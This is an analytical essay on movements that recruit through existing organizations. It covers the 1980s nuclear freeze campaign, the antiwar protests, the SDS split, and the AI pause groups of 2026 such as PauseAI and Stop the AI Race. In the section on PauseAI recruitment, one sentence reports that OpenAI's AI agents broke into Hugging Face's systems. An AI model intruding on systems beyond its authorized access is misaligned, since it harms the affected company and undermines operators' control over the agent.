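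The freeze group and the tenants began working together in April 1982 at a conference at the college. Participants split into workshops by constituency, but the labour, Black and education groups combined theirs. The combined workshop included the tenants, a medical workers' union, a prison ministry and people from legal services. Its members did not think the national petition went far enough, so they added a demand that the government transfer the money it would save on new weapons to programmes for human needs. Both the freeze group and the tenants then included this demand in their own petitions.

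This is the clearest example here of a host joining for its own reasons. The tenants could ask a neighbour to sign a petition about her rent and building as well as missiles. The original petition would have interrupted their own work, but they could circulate the new one as part of it. By circulating it themselves, they gave the campaign some of their time as well as their endorsement.

How much time is unknown. The report has no figures for signatures or for tenants who attended later meetings. Its two authors worked at the Mid-South Peace and Justice Center, so they had reason to be hopeful, but they acknowledge that the coalition still had much to do. They write that some members of the freeze group feared the new demand would put off people who wanted both disarmament and cuts in social programmes, but that nobody asked to sign had yet objected.

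California's campaign made the opposite choice. Harold Willens, a millionaire businessman who became its main backer, had similar language about social spending removed from the ballot measure because polls suggested it could lose nearly 10 percent of the vote. The measure passed by only 52 to 48 percent, so he may well have been right. But he needed a majority of millions of voters, whereas the Memphis group wanted the help of one organization with a particular interest. Wording that persuades a tenants' group to work for a cause may lose votes in a statewide election.

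Other local groups adapted the argument without changing the central demand. In Lincoln, Nebraska, activists contrasted military spending with cuts to farm programmes. In West Virginia, activists published a budget that linked the state's unemployment to the cost of weapons.

### Why was the freeze so easy to adopt?

The core demand was short enough to explain on a doorstep. Kehler had found it hard to talk to his neighbours about SALT II, which set separate limits for different weapons, or to say whether such a modest treaty deserved support. With the freeze, he could ask a neighbour what she thought of both countries stopping the arms race at the same time.

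The campaign also asked both superpowers to freeze, which mattered because most Americans feared nuclear weapons and distrusted the Soviet Union. In the polls that Kemper cites, more than 80 percent wanted the superpowers to agree to stop making nuclear weapons, while 82 percent opposed disarmament by the United States alone. A pastor could support a mutual freeze without asking his congregation to trust Moscow. In a New York Times/CBS poll, 72 percent favoured a freeze, but the proportions roughly reversed if it would leave the Soviet Union with an advantage.

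Finally, any meeting could vote on the freeze, and a town, a parish council or a union convention could pass the same resolution with few changes. When Californians learned that state law did not allow a national question on the ballot, a lawyer helped them reword the proposal as an instruction to the governor to write to the president. Each vote gave activists a date to work towards and a result to show the next organization.

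All this made it easy to collect endorsements for the freeze, but it also made the campaign a weak test of whether groups can overcome Olson's free-rider problem. Raising a hand at a meeting takes a few seconds, so people need little solidarity or fear of reproach to do it. The Montgomery boycott was a much harder test because participants had to stay off the buses for a year.

The number of official bodies that endorsed the freeze nevertheless grew remarkably fast.

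| Date | Town meetings | City councils | County councils | State legislatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1982 (Time) | 257 | 31 | not given | 6 |
| September 1982 (Southern Exposure) | 446 | 276 | 56 | 17 |
| November 1983 (Wittner) | not given | more than 370 | 71 | 23 (one or both houses) |

These counts are not perfectly comparable. Kemper cites a total of only 12 state legislatures for 1982, perhaps because some counts included states where only one house had voted. But different definitions are unlikely to explain a ninefold increase in the number of city councils counted within six months.

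Larger numbers of people also took part as individuals. In March 1982 the campaign's national office, in St. Louis, estimated that it had 20,000 volunteers. On 12 June, between 750,000 and a million people marched to a rally in New York's Central Park with the theme "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs". It was the largest political demonstration in US history until then. Campaigners also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the US and Soviet missions to the United Nations. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the US electorate. It won in nine of the states and lost in only three of the local votes. About 18 million people voted on the question, 60 percent of them in favour.

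For every volunteer in the spring, there were more than a hundred signatures by June and about five hundred yes votes by November. The march is the best evidence of turnout, because attending took a day or more and often a long bus ride. But we can't tell from the size of the crowd how many people came with a church or a union and how many came with a friend.

### What else could explain the growth?

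Many people at the time credited Reagan with the campaign's growth. His administration was expanding the nuclear arsenal, and in October 1981 he told newspaper editors that the United States and the Soviet Union might exchange tactical nuclear weapons on the battlefield without either launching an all-out attack. Kehler remembered a joke that the campaign doubled in size every time Reagan opened his mouth. By early 1982, more than half of Americans in one poll saw him as a nuclear risk-taker.

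Reagan's words almost certainly helped, but they can't explain the vote in western Massachusetts, which took place the day he won the presidency. They also don't explain why alarmed people turned to a freeze resolution instead of buying a book, building a shelter or voting for a different party. Kemper points out that Americans' opinions about nuclear weapons barely changed between the Second World War and the end of the 1980s. If she is right, the campaign didn't have to convert many people. It gave those who were already uneasy something specific to support, and Reagan gave them a reason to support it that year.

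The dispute over new US missiles in Europe is a weaker explanation. In October 1981 about 250,000 people marched in Bonn, and other large marches followed in London, Rome, Brussels and Paris. The marches made the front pages of American newspapers and may have encouraged US activists. But the two movements had different aims. European campaigners complained that the freeze gave too little attention to the missiles that worried them most, and there is no sign that voters in Vermont were thinking mainly of those missiles.

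Press attention is a stronger explanation for the campaign's growth, but the campaign's initial spread across the country probably owed more to existing peace networks than to reporters. After the Massachusetts vote in 1980, Kehler telephoned newsrooms until three in the morning, but only *The Nation* and a few peace and religious journals ran the story. Forsberg told WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, that in those early years people thought there was no movement because there was nothing about it in the national news. Even so, the campaign had operations in 48 states by November 1981.

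The freeze became a national story within days of the Vermont votes of March 1982. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in the Senate about a week later, and city endorsements rose sharply in the following months. Kehler said the news coverage spread the word faster than the campaign could. Foundations called to ask where to send money, without waiting for a proposal.

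The June march also became much larger than its planners had expected. In November 1981 an AFSC organizer hoped to bring 100,000 people to New York, and at least 700,000 came. The coalition had grown in the meantime, and some 130 organizations eventually sponsored the march, according to culture-of-peace.info. But if the sponsors had expected their own members to fill Central Park, they would presumably have planned for a larger crowd. News coverage and alarm about the arms race probably brought many people whom no sponsor had recruited.

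Direct mail mattered most in California. Willens paid for media consultants and professional mailings, and the campaign there collected more than 700,000 signatures, about twice as many as it needed. Volunteers collected many of these, so the mailings don't account for the whole total. But a letter from a stranger can be enough to persuade someone to sign, because signing is a small, private act, like the donations McCarthy studied in the abortion conflict.

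The campaign's geography lends some support to Oberschall. The freeze did better in the North and West than in the South, and within the South it was strongest in states such as West Virginia and Arkansas, where the Pentagon spent little. We would expect this if hosts avoid causes that threaten their members' livelihoods. But the South was also more conservative, which could explain much of the pattern. There were also exceptions, such as South Dakota, where eight city councils passed freeze resolutions despite the state's 150 missile sites and large military payroll.

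Existing organizations probably played the largest part in the campaign's growth before March 1982. They supplied the organizers, the mailing lists and many of the meetings that produced the Vermont votes. Afterwards the press and Reagan probably influenced the speed of growth more, although organizations still turned public interest into resolutions and ballot measures. To be more certain, we would need a comparison of similar towns with and without an AFSC organizer, like the one Andrews and Biggs made for the sit-ins.

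### Was the campaign orchestrated?

The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly argued in 1983 that the freeze was a professional lobbying operation, not a spontaneous grassroots movement. According to her, it was run by twenty organizations whose representatives met every Monday in a house near the US Capitol. They assigned up to four groups to each member of Congress and set dates for telephone calls and letters. She claimed that half of the organizations were tax-exempt bodies that were supposed to stay out of politics or had such a body in-house. She also thought they had little popular support, since a national demonstration at the Capitol that March had drawn only about 4,000 people.

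Reagan made a more serious charge in November 1982, when he told a press conference that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate the campaign. He cited two *Reader's Digest* articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman replied that, according to FBI and CIA officials, there was no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated the movement. A declassified FBI report supported the chairman the following March.

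Kehler rejected the idea that a central group had created the local ones, saying that the national office could not even keep track of them. Whenever it printed a list of freeze groups, dozens more had made contact before the list went out. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the White House's private papers support him. In April 1982 an aide, Red Cavaney, warned a colleague of the issue's "grassroots strength" and thought it would be exceedingly difficult to neutralize the movement completely. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, chaired a group from several departments and the CIA that sent officials around the country to speak against the freeze.

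Schlafly was right that the campaign had a plan and, by 1983, a well-coordinated lobby. Forsberg and Sommaripa had written their strategy three years earlier, and AFSC's organizers were paid to carry out their part of it. But a planned campaign can also have real local support, as the Nashville sit-ins did, and nobody in Washington could make 160 Vermont towns vote for the freeze.

Besides disarmament organizations, her list of the Monday groups includes the American Baptist Church, the United Church of Christ, the Unitarian Universalist Association and the National Association of Social Workers. If she described the meetings accurately, these host organizations lent the freeze their Washington offices and staff time as well as endorsing it. Her list does not show how many Baptists or social workers wrote to Congress themselves.

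## What does a movement give up when it recruits through other organizations?

An organization that lends a movement its offices and staff can take them back. The organization's own work also usually has a stronger claim on people's free evenings than the movement does. The nuclear freeze campaign grew quickly through such organizations and shrank almost as quickly after 1983.

### The freeze after 1983

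In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. Three weeks later it released money for the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate, which had a Republican majority, defeated a similar resolution. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won 49 of the 50 states. Press coverage had already declined, according to Wittner, and in 1987 the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign merged with SANE, an older disarmament organization.

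Public support for the freeze held steady, at least at first, while the campaign's activity declined. Wittner reports that five polls in 1983 found an average of 72 percent in favour and 20 percent against, almost the same as in 1982.

Nobody seems to have counted how many churches and unions stopped working on the freeze, but more is known about its funding. Robert Kleidman, in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations* (1994), reports that foundations and large donors began funding the campaign after it took off, and that most of this money disappeared after 1984. The national office then did less for local groups. Kleidman also cites estimates that the wider peace movement had as many as 10 million participants in 6,000 organizations at its peak in the mid-1980s, and half a million in 7,500 organizations by the end of the decade. By those estimates, the average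 number of participants per organization would have fallen from about 1,700 to fewer than 70. We would expect such a drop if the large audiences recruited through other organizations left and small committed groups stayed, though such round figures can't prove it.

The organizations that hosted the freeze campaign may also have thought their work was done. The sociologist David Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, argues that people stop mobilizing when political institutions appear able to manage a problem, even if they have not solved it. In April 1982 Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and by 1985 his government was negotiating with the Soviet Union again, so a parish that had passed a freeze resolution in 1982 could reasonably move on to other issues.

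Wittner's view is roughly that the campaign had achieved enough by then for its hosts' departure to do little harm. He notes that by the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing and were reducing their arsenals, and that the first President Bush's administration consulted Forsberg. He gives the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev much of the credit, but argues that Western disarmament groups had influenced Gorbachev's thinking. It is hard to say how much of this the freeze campaign caused. The campaign was in no position to demand more in 1987, when the first of the large agreements was signed.

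### Democrats and the antiwar movement

We have better evidence on why people left a more recent movement, the US protests against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which collapsed between 2007 and 2009. Heaney and Rojas (2011), in *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention*, used 5,398 surveys of demonstrators to explain the collapse. They argue that many Democrats had marched because they opposed the Republicans. These Democrats left when their party won Congress in 2006 and the presidency in 2008, although neither war had ended and Barack Obama sent more troops to Afghanistan.

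The surveys covered 27 protests, and Heaney and Rojas also interviewed 40 antiwar leaders. According to a University of Michigan press release, *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), the share of participants who were Democrats fell from 37 percent in January 2009 to 19 percent that November, while the share who belonged to third parties rose from 16 to 34 percent. Over the whole period from 2007, the Democratic share fell from about 50 to roughly 20 percent, according to a Wall Street Journal summary quoted by Econlib (2011). More than 100,000 people attended the march in Washington on 27 January 2007, but by October 2009 protests were drawing hundreds.

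The departure of Democrats can't directly explain the whole collapse in turnout. If Democrats made up half of 100,000 marchers in 2007 and a fifth of 500 in 2009, then 49,900 Democrats had stopped coming, but so had 49,600 other people. This is only a rough calculation, because a national march and an ordinary protest are not really comparable, but the crowds would have remained very large if only the Democrats had left.

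Heaney and Rojas think the movement's broadest coalition broke up when the Democrats withdrew, leaving smaller and more radical groups to organize separately. Their later book, *Party in the Street*, adds that antiwar leaders stopped sponsoring lobby days in Congress after the 2006 election, according to a passage quoted in ZNetwork's *It's the Blind Partisanship*. So the movement seems to have lost organizers and connections as well as marchers. The recession and falling American casualties in Iraq probably contributed too.

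These Democrats had mostly come as individuals, so they are not a pure case of bloc recruitment. The closest to a host organization was MoveOn, a liberal group that mobilizes its supporters online. Good Authority, a political science site, describes how the coalition between such groups and the antiwar movement broke down. The larger problem was that one election affected all of them at once. A movement may lose one church when its pastor retires, but it can lose most of its Democratic organizations after a single election.

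Close ties to a party can also help. Good Authority's *What happened to the antiwar movement*, a review of the book, compares three movements and concludes that the conservative Tea Party was the most successful and the closest to a party. Heaney and Rojas measured this closeness by how often newspaper articles associated each movement with its party. In an extract in Econlib (2015), the antiwar figure averaged 60 percent after thirteen and fourteen months, the same as the Tea Party's at that stage. It averaged about 28 percent in the second to fourth years, lower than the Tea Party's but higher than that of Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against economic inequality.

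The Tea Party's success is only a partial counterexample. The movement began in 2009, when the Republicans had just lost the White House, so party loyalty was drawing people to protests, as it had for antiwar Democrats under George W. Bush. It also had rich donors who wanted lower taxes. The comparison suggests that a movement can recruit well through a party while that party is in opposition.

### Whose demand is it?

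A host can ask for changes to the movement's demand before it joins. It may want to remove something that would upset its members or add something they care about, as the public housing tenants in Memphis did. The more the movement needs the host, the harder these changes are to refuse.

*Coalitions and Political Movements* (Rochon and Meyer, 1997), a collection of studies of the nuclear freeze, treats the campaign as a coalition. A coalition's demand has to be acceptable to groups that want different things. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017), a review of research, cites work by Kleidman and Rochon on the difficulty this creates for national organizations, which have to satisfy both their coalition partners and their own local members, whose interests may differ.

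The wording of the freeze shows how a demand can weaken as it gains allies. In her "Call," Forsberg asked both governments to adopt a freeze. In their 1982 resolution, Kennedy and Hatfield asked them to "decide when and how to achieve" one. The House added a provision in 1983 that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. Many members of Congress voted for this version and, a few weeks later, for the MX missile.

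Kleidman reports that several critics believed the campaign became more moderate because of sponsors tied to the Democratic Party and to businesses hurt by Reagan's policies. He agrees that this may have happened, but points out that outside money also let the national office help local groups more. And the freeze was a moderate proposal from the beginning.

The Ogoni people of Nigeria's Niger Delta made a larger concession. Their main goals were indigenous rights and autonomy. Van Dyke and Amos describe research by Clifford Bob, who found that the Ogoni played down these goals and emphasized environmental damage and economic exploitation to win the support of groups such as Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International. These allies made the Ogoni cause known around the world, while neighbouring peoples with similar grievances and less skilled leaders failed to attract such support.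 The Ogoni might well have made the same choice again, but the cause their allies publicized differed somewhat from their original one.

Not every coalition needs this kind of compromise. In Jeffrey Haydu's study of the American campaign for pure food in the late nineteenth century, which Van Dyke and Amos also review, farmers blamed big business in the East for bad food. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union thought impure food gave people an appetite for alcohol, and the National Consumers' League appealed to women as protectors of the household. The three groups campaigned together without agreeing on a reason. Van Dyke and Amos suggest that this works in loose alliances, while groups that meet often and plan events together need to agree on more.

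How much a movement gives up probably also depends on how specific its demand is. Three organizations can have different reasons for supporting a law against adulterated milk and still want the same law. Meyer notes that people could march under the same slogan about nuclear weapons and want different policies. Some opponents of antiballistic missiles, for example, wanted to preserve nuclear deterrence, while others saw stopping these missiles as a step towards ending the arms race. A short slogan lets both groups join, but they will discover their disagreement when somebody drafts the treaty.

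### Does organization dampen protest?

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward made the best-known case against building formal organizations in *Poor People's Movements* (1977). The book covers the movements of unemployed and industrial workers in the 1930s, the civil rights movement, and the welfare rights movement, in which both had taken part. Piven and Cloward argue that because poor people have little money and few connections, their main source of power is disruption, such as stopping work, refusing to pay rent or filling the jails. Officials then make concessions to restore order.

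Such moments of unrest are brief. In Piven and Cloward's account, organizers waste them by enrolling members, electing officers and raising money. Officials and foundations gladly help, because an organization with an office is easier to deal with than a crowd. The leaders then have a budget to protect and start to discourage the disruption that made officials listen to them. When the unrest ends, officials no longer need the organization, and the outside support disappears.

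Piven and Cloward's example from experience was the National Welfare Rights Organization, which George Wiley built from local groups after the protests of 1966. They had wanted organizers to help as many eligible families as possible claim welfare, hoping the cost would force the federal government to guarantee an income to the poor. Wiley chose instead to build a membership organization, which went bankrupt in 1975.

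If they are right, recruiting through host organizations should be especially bad for disruptive protest. A new protest group has little to lose, but a church could lose its building or tax exemption, and a union has contracts that may forbid it to strike.

Several sociologists in the resource mobilization tradition, including J. Craig Jenkins in 1979 and William Gamson and Emilie Schmeidler in 1984, replied that disruption itself usually takes organization. Somebody has to choose the target, keep people together when the police arrive and find money for bail. Gamson's earlier book, *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), studied 53 American protest groups between 1800 and 1945. Centralized and bureaucratic groups won more than others, and so did groups that used disruptive tactics. This is a problem for Piven and Cloward, because it suggests that a group can benefit from both organization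 and disruption. But Gamson sampled only groups, so he could not compare organized protest with riots or wildcat strikes that had no organization behind them.

The civil rights evidence partly supports each side. The Montgomery boycott relied on the churches' organization, but in the sit-ins, small CORE chapters seemed to matter more than the size of the NAACP branch. This is close to what Piven and Cloward recommended, a network of committed organizers rather than a mass membership.

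Paid officials do not always restrain an organization. Jenkins found that in the National Council of Churches, paid staff were more radical than ordinary members. Outside funders may have more influence. Kleidman cites a 1986 study in which Jenkins and Craig Eckert argue that wealthy donors responded to the civil rights movement by funding its moderate, professional organizations instead of its grassroots groups. A host that pays for its own work, such as a congregation funded by its members' donations, therefore has less reason to fear a foundation's disapproval.

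### How Progressive Labor split SDS

An organized group can also try to take over the movement it joins. Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), the largest organization of the US student left in the 1960s, had open membership and distrusted formal leadership. In 1965 it removed a constitutional clause that barred communists. Progressive Labor, a small Maoist party, dissolved its own student antiwar group early the next year and sent the members into SDS.

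They were a minority, but they agreed on their position before each meeting and voted together. If 20 of the 100 people at a meeting belong to such a caucus and the other 80 split evenly, the caucus wins 60 to 40. Its opponents need more than 50 of those 80 votes to win. The caucus's share of the room also grows during the evening as unaffiliated students go home to study.

SDS's national leaders eventually formed their own faction, the Revolutionary Youth Movement. At the June 1969 national convention in Chicago, they walked out with their supporters and declared Progressive Labor expelled. Both sides then claimed the name SDS. The leadership's Weatherman wing kept the national office, closed it within a year and went underground to plant bombs. Tens of thousands of students who had joined SDS to oppose the war belonged to neither faction and no longer had a national organization.

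Progressive Labor is an extreme case, however. It came with its own programme for the movement, which a congregation or a nurses' union rarely has, and nobody in SDS had recruited it for its members or its meeting hall. Its opponents did at least as much damage by copying its methods. An organization can limit the power of a caucus by giving each affiliated group the same number of votes. But then a small party has a reason to set up several groups, and a church of 2,000 may resent having no more say than a reading circle.

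A split need not destroy a movement either. Heaney and Rojas (2008), in *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement*, studied what happened when the two main coalitions against the Iraq war stopped working together. The break weakened ties between the former partners, but organizations outside the quarrel could still connect people on both sides. Host organizations may have helped here, because a church that has taken no side can keep working with everyone.

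### When do paid staff help volunteers?

Kleidman compared three American peace campaigns, all founded by existing peace groups, to see how paid staff affect volunteer activity. They were the Emergency Peace Campaign, which tried to keep the United States neutral before the Second World War; SANE, which began by campaigning against nuclear tests; and the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign.

| | Emergency Peace Campaign, 1936–37 | SANE, 1957–63 | Freeze Campaign, 1979–86 |
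|---|---|---|---|
| **Paid staff at peak** | 200 | 12 | 80, including 55 in local and state groups |
| **Highest yearly budget, in 1984 dollars** | almost $2 million | $760,000 | $1.3 million (national office) |
| **Local chapters** | almost 1,700 | 175 | 1,800 |
| **Volunteers** | 3,000–4,000 | 4,000–7,000 | 45,000–72,000 |

The Emergency Peace Campaign had nearly as many chapters as the freeze, but most consisted of one or two people who helped run meetings that the national office had planned. Wealthy Quaker families paid for most of the campaign. The staff used existing networks for limited tasks, such as asking clergy to give speeches. They did not want large numbers of new activists, partly because the pacifist groups were afraid of creating a rival. The campaign had at most 20 volunteers per employee, while the freeze had more than 500. When the national office closed, all the chapters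 closed too.

Freeze staff mostly encouraged local initiative. They sent materials to chapters, trained volunteers and urged them to adapt the campaign to their own towns. After leading Democrats adopted the freeze, the national office expanded its lobbying in Washington, which took priority over a plan to hire more field organizers. In Kleidman's view, the staff had effectively handed leadership of the campaign to politicians. But many local chapters survived the national office's decline, and some kept growing.

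So the same employees could help volunteers in one year and discourage them in another. Kleidman finds that staff can inhibit volunteers, do their work for them or help them do it, and that each organization showed some mixture of these effects. His evidence comes from only three campaigns, and his volunteer numbers for SANE and the freeze are estimates based on the number of chapters. He was also an active member of the freeze campaign, which may have made him more sympathetic to it. But the chapters fared very differently, and his explanation that volunteers in the later campaigns had run something of their own is plausible.

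### When does fast growth last?

The political scientist Hahrie Han draws a related distinction between mobilizing and organizing in *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014). Mobilizing means getting as many people as possible to act, usually by making the action easy and letting each person decide how much to do. Organizing means developing people's ability to lead by giving volunteers real responsibility, having them work together and coaching them afterwards. Han compared more and less active chapters of two national associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors, and found that the most active chapters did both.

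Host organizations make mobilizing very easy. If a pastor can fill a hall with one announcement, nobody in the movement has to learn how to do it, and the movement may not notice that it lacks this skill until the pastor loses interest. Suppose 20 congregations each send 50 people to a march. If all 20 then turn to other causes, the movement loses 1,000 people. But if it has trained three people in each congregation to run meetings and recruit others, and half of them stay, it still has 30 organizers whom the congregations know and trust, and who can ask again when circumstances change. Training all 60 takes time that the movement could have spent approaching more congregations, so it grows more slowly at first.

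Training won't keep a host that has no further reason to take part. Montgomery's churches stayed with the boycott for over a year because giving up meant their members would have to ride segregated buses. A parish that endorsed the freeze had no comparable reminder of the problem, and often had nothing left to do after the vote. Growth through hosts is most likely to last when the hosts' members have a continuing stake in the result and regular work to do. It also helps if the hosts don't all depend on the same party or donor. PauseAI, which campaigns against a danger that most people don't encounter in daily life, has tried to guard against drift through its own rules, but those rules don't give hosts a reason to stay.

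## How do AI pause groups recruit their members?

AI pause groups recruit mostly online and one person at a time. Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 on a Discord server, where the first members joined weekly calls. Some volunteers then set up groups in their own countries by handing out leaflets or approaching politicians. This history comes from *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 strategy post by da Rui and Fournes. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive and the post asks readers for money, so it probably presents the organization favorably. The post doesn't cover PauseAI US, a separate organization with its own leaders.

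By mid-2026 PauseAI had more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people applied to volunteer each month. It hopes to grow by having organizers train others to become organizers, which da Rui and Fournes call "recursive organising" and credit partly to Ella Baker. In Germany, a possible leader for a new local group emerges among the volunteers or through the AI safety and effective altruism communities (effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good). A full-time volunteer then travels to the group's city, helps run a first event and brings the group into a monthly call. Existing networks do supply some recruits, but the people in these networks already worry about AI.

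Training organizers can produce fast growth, but only if the organizers stay. If 20 organizers each train one more every six months, and the new ones do the same, there will be 320 after two years, as long as nobody leaves. If half of them leave every six months, there will still be 20. Some of PauseAI's early groups ended because one or two people became busy or moved away.

News has brought in recruits much faster than training could. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva published as *Pull the plug*. The nuclear freeze also grew faster once the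 press began covering it. But 681 sign-ups across 17 countries is an average of only 40 per country, and filling in a form takes much less effort than going to a protest.

### Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race

Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in the United States in January 2026. The group wants an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control, and it hopes to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 presidential election. In what it calls a "snowflake" method, paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams. The group particularly wants to recruit students, parents and people in small cities or rural areas, and it is concentrating on states that vote early in the presidential primaries. Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate organization 350.org, became its director in August.

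The nuclear freeze campaign's staff worked in much the same way at their best. A volunteer leader still has to find her team. She might put up a notice in the library or ask for half an hour at her parish supper, but only the supper would give her an audience of people who know one another. The group planned public talks on AI risk in towns across the country for 14 November. It admits it's too early to know whether volunteers will stay and run teams without close supervision.

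Stop the AI Race concentrates on marches. Its leader, Michaël Trazzi, is a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. According to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), the group's only demand is that the head of every major AI laboratory publicly commit to pausing if all the others credibly do the same. Only a handful of executives can grant this demand, so a parish that supports it can do little except send people to the march, whereas a town meeting could support the nuclear freeze by passing a resolution.

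The marchers also seem to come from a narrow circle. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the group's San Francisco march in March 2026 as mostly male and nearly all white. One sign alluded to the words OpenAI's board used when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, which would have meant little to most passers-by. The July march drew a more varied crowd of students, AI workers and long-time residents. Who marches matters for later recruitment because freeze supporters spread their resolution through the churches and unions they already belonged to, which an engineer whose friends are all engineers can't do.

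### Partners and crowds

PauseAI's French group, which has more than a hundred paying members, has already worked with six partner organizations on a campaign about AI and jobs. The campaign included demonstrations in three cities and used the fear of unemployment to start a conversation about larger dangers. Da Rui and Fournes do not name the partners or say how many of their members took part, so the partners may have contributed anything from an endorsement to a large turnout.

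In February 2026, PauseAI organized a march in London with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that a film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion had started Pull the Plug a few months earlier, so it was a coalition partner rather than a host. The march passed the offices of several AI companies and ended in an assembly, where people discussed their fears in small groups. PauseAI says that those who came because of AI's present harms ended up supporting a pause too.

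The turnout figures for these protests are rough. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* gives only "hundreds" for a second London march in November. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* repeats the San Francisco Chronicle's figure for the San Francisco march in July, but Financial Express's figure is about twice as high. The earliest count here, from ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024), covers one of 14 cities where PauseAI protested that week.

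| Protest | Organizer | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| London, May 2024 | PauseAI | about 20 (ReadWrite) |
| London, summer 2025 | PauseAI | a few dozen (Transformer) |
| London, February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | about 300 at the peak; 500 over the day, by Pull the Plug's count (Transformer) |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | Stop the AI Race | nearly 200, by Trazzi's count (Financial Express); between a few dozen and a couple of hundred (Transformer) |
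| San Francisco, July 2026 | Stop the AI Race | about 400 (Financial Express); more than 200 (Hindustan Times) |
| London, November 2026 | PauseAI UK | "hundreds" (Yeni Şafak) |

From May 2024 to February 2026, the London crowds doubled about every five and a half months. At that rate, the November march would have drawn around 900 people. "Hundreds" is consistent with 900, but also with no growth since February, despite the alarming news in between.

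### Who organized "Freeze AI Now"?

On 20 October 2026, students and activists in about 50 US cities and campuses walked out to call for a freeze on AI development. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit less than two months old, organized the walkout. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national unions. Irreplaceable wants the public to have "a say" in how companies use AI and "a stake" in the economy it creates. It also wants "a slowdown", by which it means preventing the development of systems that could threaten humanity.

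The event listed more supporting organizations than any other AI protest described here. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* names 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race, but not PauseAI. The same page invokes the nuclear freeze with the line "They walked out in 1982." But the large march of June 1982 took place on a Saturday, so most people had no work or class to leave.

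About two dozen people came to OpenAI's San Francisco office, KQED reports, far fewer than joined Trazzi's Saturday march in the same city in July. Nobody seems to have published a national total, so we know that 18 organizations lent their names but not how many of their members walked out.

Most of the partners are campaigning groups, so this was largely a coalition. National Nurses United, a trade union, is the clearest host on the list, but there is no report of how many nurses took part. In Boston, the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association spoke for the demonstrators, but Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) quotes him on what teachers want from schools, such as "educators, not ed-tech". The best sign of an existing group bringing people comes from Florida A&M University. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reports that students there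 organized with Dream Defenders, a racial justice group, and made AI surveillance their main concern, but it doesn't give the number of students.

The organizer's timetable makes a low turnout of members less surprising. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets aside 2026 for building a base of supporters, and the group intends to bring together unions, faith leaders, teachers and parents' organizations only in 2027. Forsberg's plan for the nuclear freeze was to bring in organizations first and then build a base of supporters.

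Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* doubts that the campaign is grassroots. It reports that Irreplaceable had been planning for more than 100 colleges, was paying organizers $2,000 a week, had not named its donors, and employed a strategist who also worked for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. Phyllis Schlafly made a similar complaint about the nuclear freeze. It is fair to criticize undisclosed donors, but paid organizers can't make students leave a lecture, and very few people came in San Francisco.

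### Why does PauseAI limit its alliances?

PauseAI worries that a movement can grow quickly and end up campaigning for something else, and the October walkouts suggest that this fear is reasonable. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reports that an organizer in Denver called for a statewide moratorium and rules for data centers. In Washington, the organizers had asked for a freeze on AI development, but Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* presented the protest as one against data centers. A state ban on new data centers would do little to stop a company from training its next model elsewhere.

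PauseAI also wants to avoid partisanship. Da Rui and Fournes think it needs a mass following within two or three years, which it can't build from one side of politics. Most of Irreplaceable's partners are progressive groups, so joining them could make a conservative pastor or police union harder to recruit. The antiwar movement's losses after Obama's election support this caution.

PauseAI's leaders are wary of general hostility to AI. They want the public to see PauseAI as a moderate group with a specific proposal, and they fear critics will call its members Luddites. They also refuse to ally with anyone they expect to encourage violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack.

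To keep control, PauseAI gives each national group a charter, a code of conduct and a revocable licence to use its name. Groups may add to PauseAI's basic positions but not contradict them. These rules give PauseAI some protection against an organized faction like Progressive Labor, which SDS had no simple way to exclude.

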